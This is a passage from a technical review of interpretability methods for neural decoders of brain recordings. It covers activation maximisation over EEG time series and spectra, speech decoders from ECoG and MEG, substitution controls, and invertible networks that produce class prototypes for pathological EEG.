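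The optimised signals were also stationary, looking much the same from beginning to end, whereas real trials changed noticeably after the cue. One possible reason is that the network estimates age from an ongoing rhythm, such as alpha, whose frequency rises during childhood, rather than from the response to the task. But the search could also produce a stationary signal by itself. A temporal filter responds to the rhythm it is tuned to wherever that rhythm occurs, so repeating it throughout the trial can raise the score, much as extra dog faces did in images.

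### Did the network ignore the task?

To find out, Kostas and colleagues ran the network on 26 recordings made before the tasks began, one for each test participant and task, except that one participant had not done the verb task. The network classified 15 correctly, which is close to guessing. They then took a trial for each participant and task and subtracted that person's average baseline recording from it. The network still classified 23 of these 26 trials correctly, and they concluded that it was unlikely to rely on activity unrelated to the tasks.

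The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the trials were chosen from those the network already classified correctly and with high confidence, which guaranteed a score of 26 out of 26 before subtraction. It is fairer to compare the 58% for baseline recordings with the roughly 95% for ordinary trials. That gap is still large, although the margin of error is wide with 26 recordings from nine people.

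The subtraction itself is a poor test for rhythms. Suppose a resting rhythm of amplitude a continues throughout all the recordings, with an unrelated phase in each. If the researchers subtracted the signals point by point, as their description suggests, the average of three baseline recordings contains the rhythm with a mean squared amplitude of a²/3. Because the phases are unrelated, subtracting this average adds to the power in the trial instead of removing it:

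a² + a²/3 = 4a²/3

The rhythm ends up a third more powerful on average, so a network that estimated age from resting rhythms could easily pass.

The poor result on baseline recordings is better evidence that the network depends on something in the trials. This something could be muscle activity rather than language-related brain activity, because the participants spoke aloud and the muscles of the jaw and face also produce magnetic fields. Kostas and colleagues removed eye artefacts but do not describe removing muscle activity. The network was also not trained on baseline recordings, so it may have done poorly on them only because they differed from its training data.

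The researchers also tested whether the age network's features were related to speech. They froze the network's weights, replaced its last layer with a simple classifier and trained the classifier to identify which of the three tasks a participant was doing. Its accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 46.7% for a network trained on this problem from scratch and 38.1% for always choosing the most common task. They took this as evidence that the features are related to speech. The result shows that the features contain some information about the task, but the age output may not use it.

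Finally, they replaced a growing part of each trial almost entirely with noise. The score for the correct class began to fall immediately when the noise spread outwards from the cue, but the first 250 milliseconds made no difference when it spread inwards from the ends. In both cases the decline was gradual. The brain's direct response to a cue usually lasts less than half a second, so if the network relied mainly on this response, the score should have dropped sharply once the noise covered it. A gradual decline fits better with a network that collects evidence over the whole trial, as the stationary optimised signals also suggest.

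It is less clear whether the period around the cue matters more than the ends of the trial, because the paper gives two different times for the cue. It gives 1.5 seconds when describing the data, but 0.5 seconds when describing this test, in which noise spread from that point six samples forwards for every sample backwards. If the cue was at 1.5 seconds, the noise would have reached it only after covering about 1.2 seconds of the trial, so the immediate fall in the score would have come from losing part of the wait before the cue.

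White noise is not a neutral replacement either. It has as much power at high frequencies as at low ones, so a network that associates fast activity with older children might predict an older age. Separate results for the two age groups would have shown whether this happened, but the paper only gives an average over both.

### Searching over frequencies

Sleep experts divide a night's recording into 30-second windows and assign each to a stage: awake, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep, N1 to N3 (the deepest). At 100 samples per second, a window has 3,000 values per channel. Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2022) explain in *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* that earlier studies applied activation maximisation to the samples of a time series only for inputs of about 30 time points, and that this did not work well at typical EEG lengths. The 2021 method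 therefore varies a signal's spectral content to maximise the output for the chosen stage.

This is possible because any window of N samples is a sum of waves:

x(t) = Σₖ aₖ cos(2πkt/N + φₖ)

Here aₖ is the amplitude of the wave that completes k cycles in the window, and φₖ is its phase. A search over spectral content works as follows:

1. Choose a sleep stage and a starting signal.
2. Use the Fourier transform to convert the signal into amplitudes and phases.
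3. Change some of these values.
4. Convert the result back into a time series with the inverse transform.
5. Run the time series through the decoder and check the output for the chosen stage.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, moving towards values that increase the output.

If the search uses gradients, the chain rule shows how to change each amplitude. Let g(t) be the gradient of the output with respect to the sample at time t. Then

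∂(output)/∂aₖ = Σₜ g(t) cos(2πkt/N + φₖ)

The search increases a wave's amplitude if the wave matches the gradient over the whole window. Each such change alters almost all 3,000 samples, whereas a search over samples can raise one sample without changing its neighbours.

A search over frequency coefficients can reach any signal that a search over samples can, because the transform is reversible. If the search adjusts the real and imaginary parts of the coefficients and scales them all equally, it takes the same steps as a search over samples, because AAᵀ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, where A converts coefficients to samples. The result changes only if the search favours some frequencies, keeps the phases fixed or moves whole bands together. A researcher who looks only at the power spectrum of the result loses the phase information.

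### What the search found for sleep

The stages differ both in their rhythms and in brief waveforms that occur only now and then:

| Stage | Typical rhythms | Brief events |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Alpha | Blinks and movements |
| N1 | Weaker alpha, some theta | Vertex sharp waves |
| N2 | Mixed | Sleep spindles (bursts at about 12–14 Hz) and K-complexes (large single waves) |
| N3 | Strong delta | |
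| REM | Mixed, often with theta | Rapid eye movements |

Ellis and colleagues found that their optimised signals had spectral patterns already known to accompany each sleep stage. This is a useful check on the method because researchers know roughly what a good sleep-stage classifier should use, which they don't for sex classification. Other evidence also suggests that frequencies matter for sleep staging. *Data-Efficient Sleep Staging with Synthetic Time Series Pretraining* (2024) first trained a network to identify the frequencies in artificial signals. After further training on only a few sleep recordings, the network detected stages more accurately than one without this pretraining. But a classifier whose optimised inputs match the known patterns may also depend on something else.

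Surprisingly, the result for wakefulness suggested that the classifier may have relied mainly on eye and movement artefacts. This is a reasonable way to stage sleep, since human experts also treat blinks and muscle activity as signs of wakefulness. However, it would be wrong to describe what the classifier learned as the brain activity of an awake person, and the classifier might misclassify someone who lies still with closed eyes.

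A spectrum alone cannot show that the signal was an artefact. Blinks appear in EEG at about 0.5 to 2 Hz, which overlaps with the delta waves of deep sleep. If the optimised signal for "awake" has power at 1 Hz, a researcher can reasonably suspect blinks, but only because they know from sleep research that delta waves would make little sense there.

Ellis, Miller and Calhoun later examined a sleep classifier with a method that could also detect waveforms. They trained the classifier on 214,562 windows from 78 people, using a single EEG channel between the forehead and the top of the head. Its first-layer filters were two seconds long, enough to contain a whole K-complex. They sorted the filters into three groups by their spectra, then removed one frequency band at a time from each group and measured how well the classifier still recognised each sleep stage. Removing delta from the group with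 the slowest filters impaired recognition of every stage except wakefulness. Removing any single band from any group had little effect on recognition of wakefulness.

They suggest that the classifier recognised wakefulness by waveform shape. Several bands may instead have carried the same information, so the classifier could do without any one of them. They also set short pieces of the filters to zero. A piece that looked like a vertex sharp wave mattered for nearly every stage, and pieces that looked like K-complexes had some effect on N2. This supports a role for waveform shape, but zeroing part of a filter also changes its spectrum, so the test does not fully separate shape from frequency.

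### A rerun on car engines

Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, applied the method of Ellis and colleagues to a network that detects faults from recordings of car engines. Each recording had 500 time points, and the network classified 95% of test recordings correctly. The optimised signals looked plausible but were noticeably periodic, which Schlegel and colleagues attribute to using the Fourier transform.

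They then measured how unusual the results were with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of the quantity that the covariance constraint limited in the linear example, measured from the mean of the training data. They computed it once for the network's activations and once for the signals themselves:

| | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations: largest distance in training data | 5.18 | 4.61 |
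| Activations: optimised signal | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Signals: largest distance in training data | 55.5 | 33.9 |
| Signals: optimised signal | 23,842 | 54.3 |

The activations were close to the average for each class, so the search had produced signals that the network responded to as typical members of the class, rather than the strongest possible examples. One signal was only slightly outside the range of the training data, while the other was far outside it. A signal can have a distance in the thousands without looking strange, because even a little noise counts heavily in a direction where the recordings hardly vary.

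Schlegel and colleagues also developed a search over the samples, with several penalties on differences between neighbouring time points. It produced very different signals, without obvious periodicity. They argue that if a network learns structures other than rhythms, the spectral method could produce a "rather misleading" time series. But their own signals had distances of over 50 million, so some of what they found may be patterns that only the network responds to. Because two searches on the same network can produce signals with and without a rhythm, a rhythm in an optimised EEG signal is weaker evidence that the network depends on it.

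### Timing and brief waveforms

A power spectrum gives the squared amplitude at each frequency and leaves out the phases. Moving an event τ seconds later multiplies the Fourier coefficient at frequency f by exp(−2πifτ), which changes its phase but not its amplitude. A spindle therefore has the same spectrum near the start of the window as near the end. Turning a K-complex upside down does not change its spectrum either.

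Phases also determine whether a signal contains a distinct event. For example, a 30-second window might contain 30 waves with frequencies around 13 Hz, spaced 1/30 Hz apart, each with an amplitude of 1 microvolt. The power spectrum of their sum is the same whatever their phases. If all 30 waves peak at the same moment, they add up to a burst of 30 microvolts that lasts about a second, much like a spindle. If their phases are random, they partly cancel and form a weak rhythm throughout the window, with a typical amplitude of √30, or about 5.5 microvolts.

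A decoder that responded only to bursts above 15 microvolts would detect the spindle and almost always miss the weak rhythm. A search that adjusted the amplitudes but kept random phases could reach this threshold only by strengthening the whole rhythm. The researcher would see a large peak at 13 Hz and might conclude that the decoder measures total 13 Hz activity, although a single short burst would have been enough to trigger it.

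Researchers can recover some of the timing with a spectrogram, which shows the power at each frequency over time. In *Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Networks Discriminate Adult ADHD From Healthy Individuals*, Dubreuil-Vall, Ruffini and Camprodon (2020) trained a network on spectrograms from 20 adults with ADHD and 20 without. The participants had to report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. Each spectrogram had 22 frequencies between 3 and 20 Hz, 20 time points in the first 800 milliseconds after the arrow appeared, and 7 electrodes. The network classified 88% of participants correctly.

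The researchers trained the network 400 times, leaving out a different pair of people each time. For each class, they averaged the spectrograms produced by 30 steps of gradient ascent on the class logit. The ADHD spectrogram had more power at 3–7 Hz around 100 milliseconds and less alpha power throughout. The average real spectrograms of the two groups differed in much the same way, which the researchers took as proof that the network had learned real differences between them. The match makes it unlikely that the optimised spectrograms are noise, but averaging the real spectrograms shows these differences without a network. Averaging over 400 networks adds little independent evidence, since any two of them shared at least 36 of their 38 training participants.

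The participants with ADHD were also 14 years older on average than those without it. Dubreuil-Vall and colleagues gave more weight in training to people whose age was unusual for their group. Accuracy stayed the same, so they ruled out an effect of age. With 20 people per group, this test is not conclusive, and brain rhythms change with age in adults too. The optimised spectrogram might therefore show what distinguishes older from younger adults.

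The timing in these spectrograms is also less precise than their column spacing of about 40 milliseconds, because measuring power at a given frequency takes a longer stretch of signal. Dubreuil-Vall and colleagues used a single cycle at 3 Hz, which lasts 333 milliseconds, and ten cycles at 20 Hz, which last 500. Neighbouring columns in a real spectrogram therefore share much of the same signal. A search that changes each cell separately can create differences between columns that no EEG signal could produce.

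### When phase matters

How much a spectral reading misses depends on whether the decoder uses phase. Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017) tested this in *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*. They trained one network for each of 14 people to distinguish movements of the left hand, right hand and feet from rest using EEG, with an average accuracy of 88.6%. To test whether the networks responded to amplitude, they converted real trials into frequencies, multiplied the amplitudes by random factors close to 1, kept the phases and converted the trials back. They then checked whether each layer's activations rose or fell with the amplitudes. To test the response to phase, they kept the amplitudes and shifted the phases.

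Earlier layers responded more to phase and later layers more to amplitude. Sensitivity to phase disappeared for high gamma (50–100 Hz) in the second of the four layers examined, for beta in the third and for alpha in the fourth. By the fourth layer, the network seemed to respond mainly to the strength of these rhythms, which a spectrum can show. The power spectrum of an optimised input would leave out much more for an early filter than for a late one.

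Even in the last layer, a spectrum may not fully describe what the filters respond to. Hartmann and colleagues collected the real EEG segments that most strongly activated each filter and tried to fit a sine wave to them. In the last layer, a sine wave fitted hardly better than a straight line, which they took as preliminary evidence that the filters respond to more complex shapes. Their phase test shifted the signals at all electrodes by the same amount, so it could not show whether the networks used phase differences between electrodes. A separate power spectrum for each electrode also leaves out those differences.

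Training can also make a decoder less sensitive to phase. Schwabedal, Snyder and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Classification Problems of Noisy Signals*, created extra examples of rare sleep stages by randomising the phases of real recordings. Each new example keeps the original's power spectrum and stage label, but the randomisation spreads any spindle or K-complex across the window. A network trained on many such examples should rely less on these waveforms, so the spectrum of an optimised input would probably describe that network better than it would describe one trained only on real recordings.

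## Speech decoders: choosing a target in a many-valued output

A sleep classifier has one output for each stage, so the researcher can maximise the output for the stage of interest. Some speech decoders instead predict the sound, either as a spectrum (the energy in each of several frequency bands) or as an embedding with thousands of values. No single value stands for "speech", so the researcher must construct a target, and different targets can lead to different optimised inputs for the same decoder.

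### Matching a spectrum

In *Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Speech Regression from Electrocorticography*, Angrick, Herff and colleagues (2018) worked with three people who had ECoG electrodes because of severe epilepsy. They had 18, 16 and 68 electrodes, all on the left side of the brain, and each repeated 50 to 150 phrases aloud.

Their decoder received the logarithm of the power between 70 and 170 Hz (broadband gamma), computed in 50-millisecond intervals and scaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one for each electrode. Nine consecutive intervals formed one input, which for participant 3 had 68 × 9 = 612 values. From these, a convolutional network predicted the logarithmic energy of the voice in 40 frequency bands. An optimised input for this decoder can show where and when gamma power matters, but it contains no waveform.

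Maximising one of the 40 outputs would only show what makes the decoder predict a lot of energy in one band, and the search would keep increasing the predicted loudness. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying problem, which is that a regression output has no natural reference point like the boundary between a classifier's classes. Explaining why a decoder predicts 70 decibels rather than silence is different from explaining why it predicts 70 rather than 60, so the researcher has to choose the comparison.

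Angrick and colleagues chose speech and silence. They averaged the spectrum over all the moments when a participant was speaking, and separately over all the moments of silence. For each average t, they searched for an input whose predicted spectrum matched it, by minimising

(1/40) Σₖ (fₖ(x) − tₖ)²

This is closely related to activation maximisation, because

−‖f(x) − t‖² = 2t·f(x) − ‖f(x)‖² − ‖t‖²

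The last term is constant, so matching t amounts to maximising the output along t while penalising the output's size. The penalty stops the predicted sound from becoming ever louder, but it does not make the input realistic.

### Why compare speech with silence?

Each search started with every input value at its maximum in the training data and took 600 steps with a step size of 0.01. Many inputs can match the same target. If the decoder were linear with 40 outputs, at least 572 of the 612 input dimensions would have no effect on the output, and gradient descent would not change the input along them. An electrode with no effect on the decoder's output would therefore stay at its training maximum and appear highly active in the result. It would appear equally active in the results for speech and silence, so subtracting one from the other would remove it.

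The linear decoder with weights (1, −2) shows what the subtraction can and cannot do. Add a third channel with a weight of zero, and suppose that the training maxima are 5, 2 and 3, so the output starts at 5 − 4 = 1. Let "speech" be an output of 2 and "silence" an output of 0:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Matched to speech | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Matched to silence | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3 |
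| Speech minus silence | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |

Channel 3 disappears from the difference, as it should, but the largest difference is on channel 2, which records only interference. Because the difference is proportional to the filter, it would need converting to a pattern to be read as a map of the signal.

In a linear decoder, the starting values cancel even if the searches stop early, but the number of steps still affects the map. Suppose that moving the input one unit in some direction moves the vector of 40 outputs a distance of σ, and that this direction does not interact with the others. After 600 steps, about exp(−0.3σ²) of the original error remains, which is 74% for σ = 1 and less than 1% for σ = 4. Stopping early therefore suppresses directions that only weakly affect the output, much as adding a penalty would.

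The real network was nonlinear, so the cancellation is less reliable. It used max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small group, so inputs that contribute only to the smaller values get no gradient. A brain would also almost never produce the starting input, in which every electrode is at its peak in all nine intervals. An electrode that the decoder uses in real recordings might show no difference because its neighbours produced the larger values at that starting point.

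### Does agreement with known speech areas validate the map?

For participant 3, speech and silence differed strongly in the lower motor cortex, which controls the facial muscles used in speaking. For participant 1, most of the differences were in the auditory cortex, which processes the sound of a person's own voice. The paper has no map for participant 2. Angrick and colleagues see the agreement with known speech areas as a form of validation.

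The map is a useful sanity check, since one that pointed to an electrode far from any speech area would have been a warning. But the check was easy to pass, because the electrodes, which doctors had placed for clinical reasons, covered at least some speech areas, and a result in either motor or auditory cortex would have counted as a success. Subtracting the average gamma power during silence from that during speech might have given much the same map without a decoder, but the paper does not report this comparison.

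A plausible location on the map can also reveal a problem with the decoder. The researchers want to help people who cannot speak, but a decoder that relies on the brain's response to the speaker's own voice may fail when the user is silent. The voice might also have reached the electrodes directly as vibration, because its fundamental frequency overlaps with the 70–170 Hz band. A map concentrated in one area makes direct vibration less likely but does not rule it out.

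The choice of target limits the conclusion further. An average speech spectrum combines all speech sounds, so the comparison shows how the decoder distinguishes speaking from not speaking. A decoder that had learned only this distinction could produce the same map, and the decoding results do not rule out such a decoder. For participant 3, the predicted and actual spectra had an average rank correlation of 0.58, but the researchers reconstructed whole sessions, and predicting the pauses correctly raises the correlation in every band. Using the average spectra of "s" and "a" as the two targets would have tested more directly whether the decoder had learned individual sounds.

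### Targets in an embedding

Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, ran into a similar problem when they trained networks to predict spectra from MEG and EEG. The networks mostly predicted the same broad band of energy whenever there was speech. The researchers therefore replaced the spectrum with an embedding from wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on 56,000 hours of recorded speech. Wav2vec 2.0 turns three seconds of sound into an array of features over time, and their decoder produces an array of the same size from three seconds of brain activity. Training increases the dot product of the decoder's output with the embedding of the sound the person heard, relative to its dot products with other sounds. To decode a new recording, they rank candidate sounds by the same dot product. With MEG, the correct sound came first among 1,594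 candidates 44% of the time.

To apply activation maximisation to such a decoder, write its output as one long vector z and the embedding of a chosen sound as y. Two obvious quantities to maximise are

projection = z·y / ‖y‖

cosine similarity = z·y / (‖z‖ ‖y‖)

The projection measures how far the output z extends in the direction of y. It can grow without limit and is unaffected by components at right angles to y, so the output may contain a large component unrelated to the chosen sound. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between z and y, so it penalises components at right angles to y but does not constrain the length of z.

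*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which applied activation maximisation to an image network, used a compromise that multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity. For y = (1, 0), three possible outputs score as follows:

| Output z | Projection | Cosine similarity | Projection × cosine | Squared distance to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 20 |
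| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

The projection is highest for the first output, although most of that output points in other directions. Cosine similarity is the same for the second and third, although one is twenty times as long as the other. The product of the two measures is highest for the second. But if z points directly away from y, both factors are negative and their product is positive, so the search has to exclude negative similarities. The squared distance, which Angrick and colleagues used for spectra, fixes both length and direction.

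Cosine similarity also works badly with a penalty on the size of the input. In a linear decoder without a constant term, shrinking the input a thousandfold leaves the similarity unchanged and nearly eliminates the penalty, so the search would keep shrinking the input towards zero without ever reaching a best value. Fixing the input's size at that of a typical recording avoids this.

The choice should also suit the way the decoder was trained. Semenkov and colleagues, who trained an MEG decoder on the same kind of task, scale both the output and the audio embedding to length one before comparing them. Training therefore does not determine the output's length, and a search that maximised the projection could raise it just by lengthening the output. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, scale only the audio embeddings. In their decoder a longer output makes the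 probabilities more extreme, so length can reflect confidence and the projection is a reasonable target. For a single recording, both rules rank the candidates identically, because the output's length is the same for all of them. But activation maximisation compares different inputs for one candidate, and their outputs can differ in length, so the two rules can rank the inputs differently.

Even with a suitable formula, the output direction must still be chosen. The embeddings of different sounds may share a component reflecting what all speech has in common, and an output along that component raises the scores of all candidates together. Using the difference between two embeddings, y₁ − y₂, as the direction removes the shared component, just as subtracting one logit from another does in a classifier. If both embeddings have the same length, maximising the output along this direction shows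 what makes the decoder prefer the first sound to the second.

Many other directions may have little to do with brain activity. The embeddings that Semenkov and colleagues used have 768 features at each time point. When they trained another decoder in which a learned linear map first reduced these features to 12, accuracy was essentially unchanged (39.95% compared with 40.01%). Choosing the directions in which the audio embeddings vary most worked much less well. MEG may therefore barely help to predict a direction that is important for describing sound. The decoder still returns a value for that direction, and a search can increase it, so the result may look meaningful when it is not.

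Time is harder to compress, since accuracy fell almost to chance when Semenkov and colleagues reduced each three-second embedding to a single vector. A target such as "the average embedding of speech" would therefore discard most of what the decoder uses to identify a segment. A better target would specify a sequence, such as a pause followed by a vowel.

The decoder may also be unable to produce the chosen embedding. In the main network of Semenkov and colleagues, the last layer computes all 768 features at each time point from only 75 numbers, so it cannot produce most combinations of features. One solution is to use the decoder's average output for real recordings of a given sound as the target, instead of the audio embedding.

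Experiments with CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and text into a shared space, suggest this could help. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports more realistic results when the target was an image embedding than when it was a text embedding. The researchers suspect the two kinds of embedding occupy different regions of the space. Brain and audio embeddings could differ in the same way.

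Even a well-chosen target does not make the input realistic. As with image classifiers, searching for an image that matched a text mainly produced noise with ordinary CLIP networks and recognisable features with robustly trained ones. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) explains that both natural pictures and noise-like patterns can match the same embedding.

### Replacing parts of real recordings

To find out which properties of speech their decoder relied on, Semenkov and colleagues replaced parts of real recordings with parts of other real recordings, rather than optimising inputs. They used MEG from 27 people listening to stories, after removing signals from the eyes and heart. Averaged over six trained networks, the decoder ranked the correct three-second sound first among 1,005 candidates 39.75% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

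They tested 19 features of the stories, including silence, loudness, several kinds of speech sound, and how unexpected each word was. For vowels, the test works as follows:

1. Take a test recording and mark every interval in which the listener heard a vowel.
2. Replace the MEG in these intervals with MEG that the same person produced in the same session while hearing other speech sounds.
3. Go back to the original recording and replace the same intervals with MEG from other vowels.
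4. Run the decoder on both altered recordings and find the rank of the correct sound among the 1,005 candidates.
5. Subtract the rank after step 3 from the rank after step 2, and average the result over five pairs of replacements.

Step 3 is the matched control. Any replacement removes activity specific to that moment and creates an artificial join, even though the researchers blended the edges over 20 milliseconds. Suppose the correct sound ranks 4th for the intact recording, 30th after the swap with other vowels and 70th after the swap with consonants. If we compared only the 4th and 70th places, we would attribute the whole 66-place drop to the missing vowels. But 26 of those places are lost even when vowels replace vowels, so only the remaining 40 reflect the difference between vowels and consonants.

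The decoder could still identify many of the sounds after the control replacements. The correct sound's average rank was between 23 and 154, depending on the feature, compared with 503 for random ranking. The control would be useless if the replacements had already destroyed all the information.

For 15 of the 19 features, replacing the feature did significantly more damage than the control, after correction for the number of tests. The same 15 features passed in all six networks. These are some of the results for one network:

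| Feature | Additional places lost |
|---|---|
| Silence | 75.6 |
| Loud sound | 60.8 |
| Vowels | 38.7 |
| Sudden changes in the sound | 36.2 |
| Fricatives, such as "f" | 12.8 |
| Unexpected words | 7.3 |
| Word onsets | 1.0 |
| Rare words | −3.0 |
| Lists of words in random order | −17.8 |

The numbers do not rank the features by importance. The researchers replaced far more of the signal when testing silences than when testing word onsets, because a silence can fill a large part of a recording while a word onset lasts only a moment. The features also overlap. Vowels tend to be louder than consonants, for example, so some of the effect of vowels may be an effect of loudness.

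The results for rare words and word lists were negative, meaning that the control harmed decoding more than replacing the feature did. The effect was much larger for word lists, which were passages of the stories with words in random order. Replacing the MEG from these passages with MEG from ordinary narrative gave better decoding than replacing it with MEG from other word lists. Semenkov and colleagues suggest that the brain follows speech less closely when the speech has no narrative structure, so activity during word lists contains less information about the sound.

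The comparison does not test this directly. Both replacements come from other moments, so neither contains information about the words in the test recording. Word-list activity may mislead the decoder more, for instance because its pauses fall at different intervals. The network was also probably trained on fewer word lists than ordinary sentences.

### Testing named features and finding unnamed ones

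Paired substitution avoids much of the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. Apart from the joins, every part of the altered recording was recorded from the person in the scanner, and the control has similar joins. The effect is also measured on the decoder's actual task, whereas an optimised input may drive an output far beyond its usual range through a pattern that hardly affects decisions about real recordings.

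Researchers can use this test only for features they have thought of and labelled. They also cannot separate a feature from whatever accompanies it, because each replacement copies all 208 MEG channels. If listeners tensed their jaws during loud passages, each replacement would copy the muscle activity along with the brain activity, and the test would count both as information about loudness.

Activation maximisation needs no such list. It might return a rhythm over a few sensors at the side of the head that matches none of the 19 features, and the researcher could then suspect muscle activity. But the rhythm might also serve only to cancel interference, or might never occur in real recordings. Substitution could help to decide between these possibilities. The researcher would look for real intervals with and without the rhythm and use them as replacements, so that the unnamed pattern could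 be tested as a feature. If no real interval contained the rhythm, that would suggest that the search had moved outside the range of the real data.

Both methods can miss shortcuts that do not depend on the values in the signal. Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder on recordings of varying length and replaced the MEG with random noise of the same duration. The decoder still chose correctly 66.3% of the time, because the length of a recording helped identify the sentence. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they gave all recordings the same length and kept repeated sounds from appearing in both the training and test data. Searching over inputs of fixed size cannot reveal a shortcut based on length, and neither can replacing intervals with others of equal duration.

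Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) intervened inside the decoder in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*. They used recordings from electrodes deep in the brain of one person, who spoke, mimed and imagined the same sentences. When they replaced a whole layer's activity during imagined speech with its activity during spoken speech, the correlation between the predicted and actual sound rose from 0.73 to 0.95. But after a whole layer is replaced, the later layers no longer depend on the imagined-speech recording, so the improvement does not show that the decoder had found more information in it. The paper also does not explain why the result is well above the 0.75 that the decoder normally reached for spoken speech.

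*Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta, 2026), a follow-up on the same person's data, replaced smaller parts of a layer. Replacing a single unit's activity typically changed the correlation by only about 0.0001. Replacing small groups of units had a larger effect, and adding more units eventually made the predictions worse. A direction that combines several units may therefore be a better target for activation maximisation inside such a decoder than any single unit.

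## Pathological EEG: an invertible classifier and its class prototypes

An ordinary decoder learns to classify recordings, but not how likely each recording is, so researchers have to add a penalty or a separate generative model to keep an optimised input realistic. Schirrmeister and Ball (2025), in *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, built the constraint into the decoder instead. Their network, EEG-InvNet, estimates how probable a recording is among healthy EEGs and among pathological ones, and compares the two. The optimised input for a class is the recording with the highest probability density in that class, which they can compute without a search.

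The study used the 2,993 clinical recordings in TUAB, which are labelled "pathological" or "non-pathological" according to medical reports. The pathologies include epilepsy, stroke and Alzheimer's disease. The study took two minutes of signal from each recording, at 64 samples per second, and cut it into two-second windows. With 21 electrodes, each window has 2,688 values.

### A network that also runs backwards

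An invertible network converts a window x into an equally long list of numbers, z = f(x), from which the inverse network recovers x exactly. Its main component is the additive coupling layer, which splits its input into two parts and computes

y₁ = x₁ + g(x₂)

y₂ = x₂

The function g can be any function, such as a small neural network, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting g. The layer leaves x₂ unchanged, so the inverse can compute g(x₂) again and subtract it. If g squares its input, (1, 3) becomes (10, 3), and subtracting 9 from 10 recovers the 1. Other layers rescale the channels or mix them with an invertible matrix.

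Training also gives z a simple distribution, here a normal one. The density of a recording then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p(x) = p_z(f(x)) · |det(∂f/∂x)|

The determinant measures how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. *Invertible Networks*, a chapter of Schirrmeister's thesis, gives the example f(x) = x/2. This function halves all distances, so p_z(f(x)) adds up to 2 over all x. The factor of ½ corrects the total to 1. Without it, training could raise the density of every recording just by squeezing them together. An additive coupling layer doesn't change volumes. In the squaring example, the matrix of derivatives is [[1, 2x₂], [0, 1]], whose determinant is always 1.

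### From densities to a diagnosis

EEG-InvNet has a separate normal distribution of z for each class c, with mean μ_c. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a class:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) / Σⱼ p(x | j)

A network that only maximises p(x | c) during training may classify poorly. *Invertible Networks* explains this in terms of compression. Knowing which of two classes a window belongs to saves at most one bit, while the window itself takes at least 2,688 bits, assuming one per value. Two training runs of the same network typically differ by much more than one bit. Schirrmeister and Ball therefore added a classification term and minimised

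−log p_t(c | x) − α log p(x | c)

with α = 1/2,688. The subscript t means that they divided the log densities by a learned number t before applying Bayes' theorem. Log densities add up over thousands of values, so without this step the probabilities tend to be almost exactly 0 or 1. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, had the same problem with an invertible image classifier and solved it in a similar way.

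On 276 test recordings, EEG-InvNet was about as accurate as ordinary decoders:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TCN | 86.2% |
| EEG-InvNet | 85.5% |
| Deep ConvNet | 84.6% |
| Shallow ConvNet | 84.1% |
| EEGNet | 83.4% |

The TCN (a temporal convolutional network) leads by two recordings, and each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. The results for the ordinary decoders come from an earlier study, which may have used different training data.

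Invertibility has reduced accuracy more on another task. *Deep Invertible Networks for EEG-based brain-signal decoding* (Schirrmeister and Ball, 2019) reports that an invertible network reached 82.9% accuracy when distinguishing right-hand movement from rest in five people, while two ordinary networks reached 92.5% and 93.0%. The invertible network was a preliminary version trained with a different method. Izmailov and colleagues also found that their invertible classifier was less accurate on images than the best ordinary ones, and attributed this to the limited choice of invertible architectures.

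### The class prototypes

Every layer in EEG-InvNet changes volume by the same factor for all inputs. The determinant is therefore constant, and p(x | c) is highest where f(x) equals the class mean. Running the network backwards from that mean gives the class prototype:

x_c = f⁻¹(μ_c)

This is the exact solution to activation maximisation with log p(x | c) as the output and no penalty. It would not be exact with affine coupling layers, which also multiply x₁ by a factor that depends on x₂, because the determinant would vary between inputs.

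The linear case shows the appeal of this design. Suppose f is linear, both classes have the same covariance, and training only maximises the likelihood. The prototypes are then the class averages. If the classes in the two-channel example differ only in the signal s, their averages differ only on channel 1. Subtracting one prototype from the other gives the pattern, (1, 0), even though the network classifies with the filter, (1, −2). A sensor that always recorded zero would be zero in both prototypes. The 2019 network had such a channel for technical reasons, and the signals it generated stayed close to zero on that channel in the examples shown.

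The classification term weakens this guarantee because it rewards the network for separating the classes, whether or not the prototypes match the averages. The likelihood term does little to correct errors in the class difference because that difference accounts for so few of the bits.

In the trained network, the healthy prototype had a stronger alpha rhythm than the pathological one at O1, an electrode at the back of the head, as neurologists would expect. Surprisingly, the prototypes also had clearly different average voltages over the two seconds at FP1 and FP2, on the forehead. This difference lies below 0.5 Hz, a range that many EEG studies filter out.

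To investigate, Schirrmeister and Ball removed everything above 0.5 Hz and retrained the network. It still reached 75.4%, as did a much simpler model that used only three numbers per electrode. In the real recordings, slow activity was stronger at the front of the head in healthy people and stronger at the temples in patients. The researchers say they probably would not have looked for this difference without the prototypes.

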